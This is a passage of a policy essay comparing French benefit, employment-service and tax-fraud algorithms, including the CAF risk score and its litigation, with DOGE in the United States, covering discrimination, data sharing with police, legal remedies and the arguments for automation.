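A coalition of associations challenged the score in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), the coalition objects to both the extent of the surveillance and the discrimination. A year later the Défenseure des droits, France's independent rights ombudsman, submitted observations that, according to the plaintiffs, confirmed the discrimination. Ten more organisations, including the trade union CGT, joined the case in January 2026, and La Quadrature du Net expected the public hearing in spring (*CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm*, 2026).

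On 15 January 2026 the Cnaf published the source code of a new model, which it had put into use that month. Five days later, the Cnaf was still defending the secrecy of the previous version's code, as La Quadrature du Net (2026) complained to the court. Publication is a gain, but it came after more than a year of litigation and did not cover the model the plaintiffs had originally challenged.

The new version combines two calculations, only one of which takes account of the state's pre-filling of claimants' income declarations, which began in March 2025. According to minutes of the Cnaf's ethics committee, both count towards the monthly score until March 2027, with weight shifting to the calculation for pre-filled forms in proportion to time.

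Pre-filling should reduce mistakes, and Cnaf (2026) reports that claimants accept 96 percent of the declarations without asking for a change. But according to the committee's minutes, a household that reports at least two downward corrections of 150 euros each is 2.9 times as likely to land in the target group. The committee explains that such corrections are rare and usually wrong. A claimant who correctly points out a mistake by the state faces the same suspicion, at least until somebody looks at the file.

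A working group of the Cnaf's ethics committee noted in November 2025 that the Council of Europe had been calling since 2017 for an end to such targeting models, and that a debate on random checks would be hard to avoid. Random checks would find fewer overpayments for the same amount of work, but they would spread the burden evenly and show how common errors are among people the model seldom selects, which targeted checks cannot do.

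### Jobseekers and taxpayers

France Travail, the public employment service, checks whether registered jobseekers are really looking for work and can suspend their benefits. The government wanted 1.5 million checks a year by 2027, about three times the number in 2023. In June 2024 its slide deck *Evolutions du contrôle de la recherche d’emploi* set out the limits of the existing system, part of which was already semi-automatic, and prepared a reform for 2025. The slides are public because somebody requested information about the algorithm.

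By July 2026 France Travail was testing an AI system to choose which jobseekers to check first. Drawing on an investigation by La Quadrature du Net, *France Travail utilise un algorithme IA pour repérer et contrôler les chômeurs* (Jonniaux, 2026) reported that the system sorts files by 26 criteria and was trained on 60,000 past checks. Those checks record what inspectors concluded about the people they had chosen to inspect, so if inspectors were harsher on one group, the system can reproduce that harshness. The trial had covered 7,000 files, but Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* (2026) reported that the system could eventually affect more than six million people.

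The complaint that governments build no systems to track tax evasion was already wrong for France in 2021, which complicates Guillaud's account. According to Lequesne-Roth's *La lutte contre la fraude à l’ère digitale*, the tax administration began testing algorithms against fraud in 2014, and in 2017 it made them permanent for companies and extended them to individuals. A weaker complaint about how much effort goes into fighting each kind of fraud could still hold.

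In 2025, software that cross-checks data produced the lists behind 63.1 percent of tax checks on individuals, up from 40.3 percent two years earlier, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Contrôle fiscal* (2026). The administration had aimed for 50 percent by 2027. The article's headline credits AI, but comparing two files is enough to find rent that a landlord has not declared. The share can also rise without more checks if staff select fewer files by hand. A report of the Assemblée nationale therefore asked the administration to evaluate what data mining brings in for each tax and how the total number of checks has changed.

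Staff numbers are the closest link to DOGE. The French tax administration lost roughly a quarter of its staff between its creation in 2008 and the early 2020s. The union CGT Finances lists cutting posts as one purpose of digital tools at work. In Journal du Net's *La directrice générale des finances publiques défend les méthodes du contrôle fiscal* (2026), Amélie Verdier, who runs the administration, defended its checks as effective despite the fall in staff. Most of the posts had gone before algorithms were choosing many individual taxpayers to check, so AI cannot have caused most of the cuts. AI may have made further cuts easier, which is close to Guillaud's argument about software and cost.

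### Speed and legal basis

The American tax service also lost about a quarter of its workforce, but in half a year. The French cuts took some fifteen years and came largely from not replacing retirees, so offices had time to move work online and notice what went wrong. DOGE's central body existed for less than a year, which was too little time to learn much from its mistakes.

However, a slow change can be harder to undo. DOGE attracted lawsuits and protests within weeks, whereas the CAF had been scoring households for more than ten years when the associations went to court. French agencies can also move quickly. The tax administration, for example, passed its target two years early.

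The legal difference is larger. DOGE has helped to stop spending that the legislature approved, but no French system described here has done so. The CAF checks whether households meet conditions set by law, and its score affects which households are inspected but doesn't change their entitlement. Parliament and the courts can change the rules, and La Quadrature du Net is trying to get them to do so.

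Parliament may also widen the agencies' powers. Socialist deputies in the Assemblée nationale tried to remove an article from an anti-fraud bill that would let France Travail consult telephone records and suspend benefits on mere "indices" (signs) of fraud. Such a law would strengthen the legal basis for the practice and reduce jobseekers' protection. Legality distinguishes the French case from DOGE, but it does little to answer Guillaud, who mostly objects to what governments lawfully decide to do.

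### Shared files

France has linked more of its administrative files than the contrast with DOGE might suggest. The automatic corrections at the CAF and the pre-filled declarations both depend on data exchanges with other agencies. These links can spread errors, as Guillaud fears, but they also spare claimants forms they might fill in wrongly.

Police involvement is harder to defend. Local anti-fraud committees bring the CAF, the health insurance system and France Travail together with the police. La Quadrature du Net (2026) reports that the police use these committees to request several thousand CAF checks a year and do not have to give any reason beyond suspicion. A former CAF inspector told the association that inspectors often phone police contacts to ask what is on file about a claimant, then formalise the exchange afterwards. Inspectors may also note the number plates outside a woman's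 home and have the police identify the owners to check whether she lives alone.

This is one person's testimony, relayed by an organisation that is suing. The legal texts are easier to assess. The social security code allows the judicial authorities to pass on any sign of fraud and lets social agencies exchange all "useful" information to detect it. In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net challenged these provisions and the protocols that are supposed to regulate the exchanges, which it says regulate nothing. DOGE's engineers and the French inspectors differ in rank and number, but in both cases the limit on access depends heavily on what each user considers necessary for the job.

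### Remedies

On paper, French law gives people more ways to understand and contest automated decisions. A 2016 law requires agencies to tell a person when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, and to explain its main rules on request. In 2018 the Constitutional Council added that an administration may not rely solely on an algorithm whose workings it cannot explain. A claimant can contest a CAF debt with the office and then in court.

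These rules fit risk scores badly because a score only selects households for inspection, and an inspector then decides whether they owe money. The claimant can therefore win or lose a dispute over the debt without ever discussing the selection. In a 2024 report on algorithms in public services, the Défenseur des droits asked agencies to specify what the human must do in partly automated decisions. But at the CAF, even a careful inspector does not remove the unfairness of being checked more often than one's neighbours.

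People also have to know that a system exists. In 2024 the Observatoire des algorithmes publics, a volunteer group, published an inventory of around 70 public algorithms. Agencies should have published their rules themselves, which would have made most of this work unnecessary. Espace de droits, a site backed by Amnesty International's French foundation, now offers tools for requesting explanations and personal data from the CAF and France Travail.

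Tréguer (2022), in *Face à l'automatisation des bureaucraties d'État, l'accommodement ou le refus ?*, observes that rules on transparency and audits have made a strong return as resistance to automation has grown. The CAF's published code shows why the title's choice between accommodating automation and refusing it matters. Critics can use the code to examine the new model, but a household with a high score remains just as likely to be visited by an inspector.

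### The case for automation, and for a French DOGE

French officials who favour AI usually argue that it would improve public services. In *L'IA et l'avenir du service public*, the senators Rambaud and Vermeillet argue that tax and benefit offices basically process information, and that AI could make them more humane as well as more efficient. IGAS (2026), the social affairs inspectorate, is more guarded in its joint report with the finance and interior inspectorates. It considers specialised tools the most promising, for instance against fraud or for job offers, provided that agencies develop them with their staff. It also found that each administration was experimenting with little coordination with the others.

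The word "promising" refers to future results. The report does cite a survey by an organisation of senior local officials, in which 40 percent of local government staff used AI tools without their employer's approval. This suggests that employees find the tools helpful, but it doesn't show whether the tools save money or give the public better answers.

The French tax administration, the DGFiP, says its software distributed 5,400 budget amendments among offices in 15 minutes. The software assigned 90 to 95 percent of the amendments automatically, with errors in 5 to 10 percent. Its summaries scored 15.8 out of 20, against 16.5 for those written by staff. These are good results for a tedious job, and the DGFiP says they saved its employees a weekend of work. But an official can quickly redirect a misplaced amendment, whereas the same error rate in benefit payments would affect hundreds of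 thousands of households.

In October 2026, La Lettre's *David Amiel cherche à freiner les dépenses des agents de l'État* (2026) reported that the government was considering limits on civil servants' use of AI because paying by the token was inflating its bills. Guillaud's question about a CAF agent that runs out of tokens, published five weeks later, was therefore less far-fetched than it sounds. The question is also hard to reconcile with his earlier premise that software costs little.

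Some French politicians wanted to imitate DOGE before it had done anything. In November 2024 Guillaume Kasbarian, then minister for the civil service, congratulated Musk on his appointment and looked forward to sharing best practices against excessive bureaucracy. Valérie Pécresse, the conservative president of the Paris region, called for an anti-bureaucracy "committee of the axe". Their aim deserves better support than DOGE's results provide. By December 2025 Musk himself called DOGE only "somewhat successful" and said he would not do it again, according to The Observer's *Musk has shut Doge but does it leave a data trail?* (2025).

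In one respect their case is stronger in France than in Washington. Pay accounts for about a fifth of all French public spending, including local government and hospitals, so staff cuts could save far more than in the American federal budget. Many public employees are teachers and nurses, though, and most tenured civil servants are very hard to dismiss. A French government seeking the kind of savings DOGE wanted would probably have to wait for people to retire, as the tax administration did.
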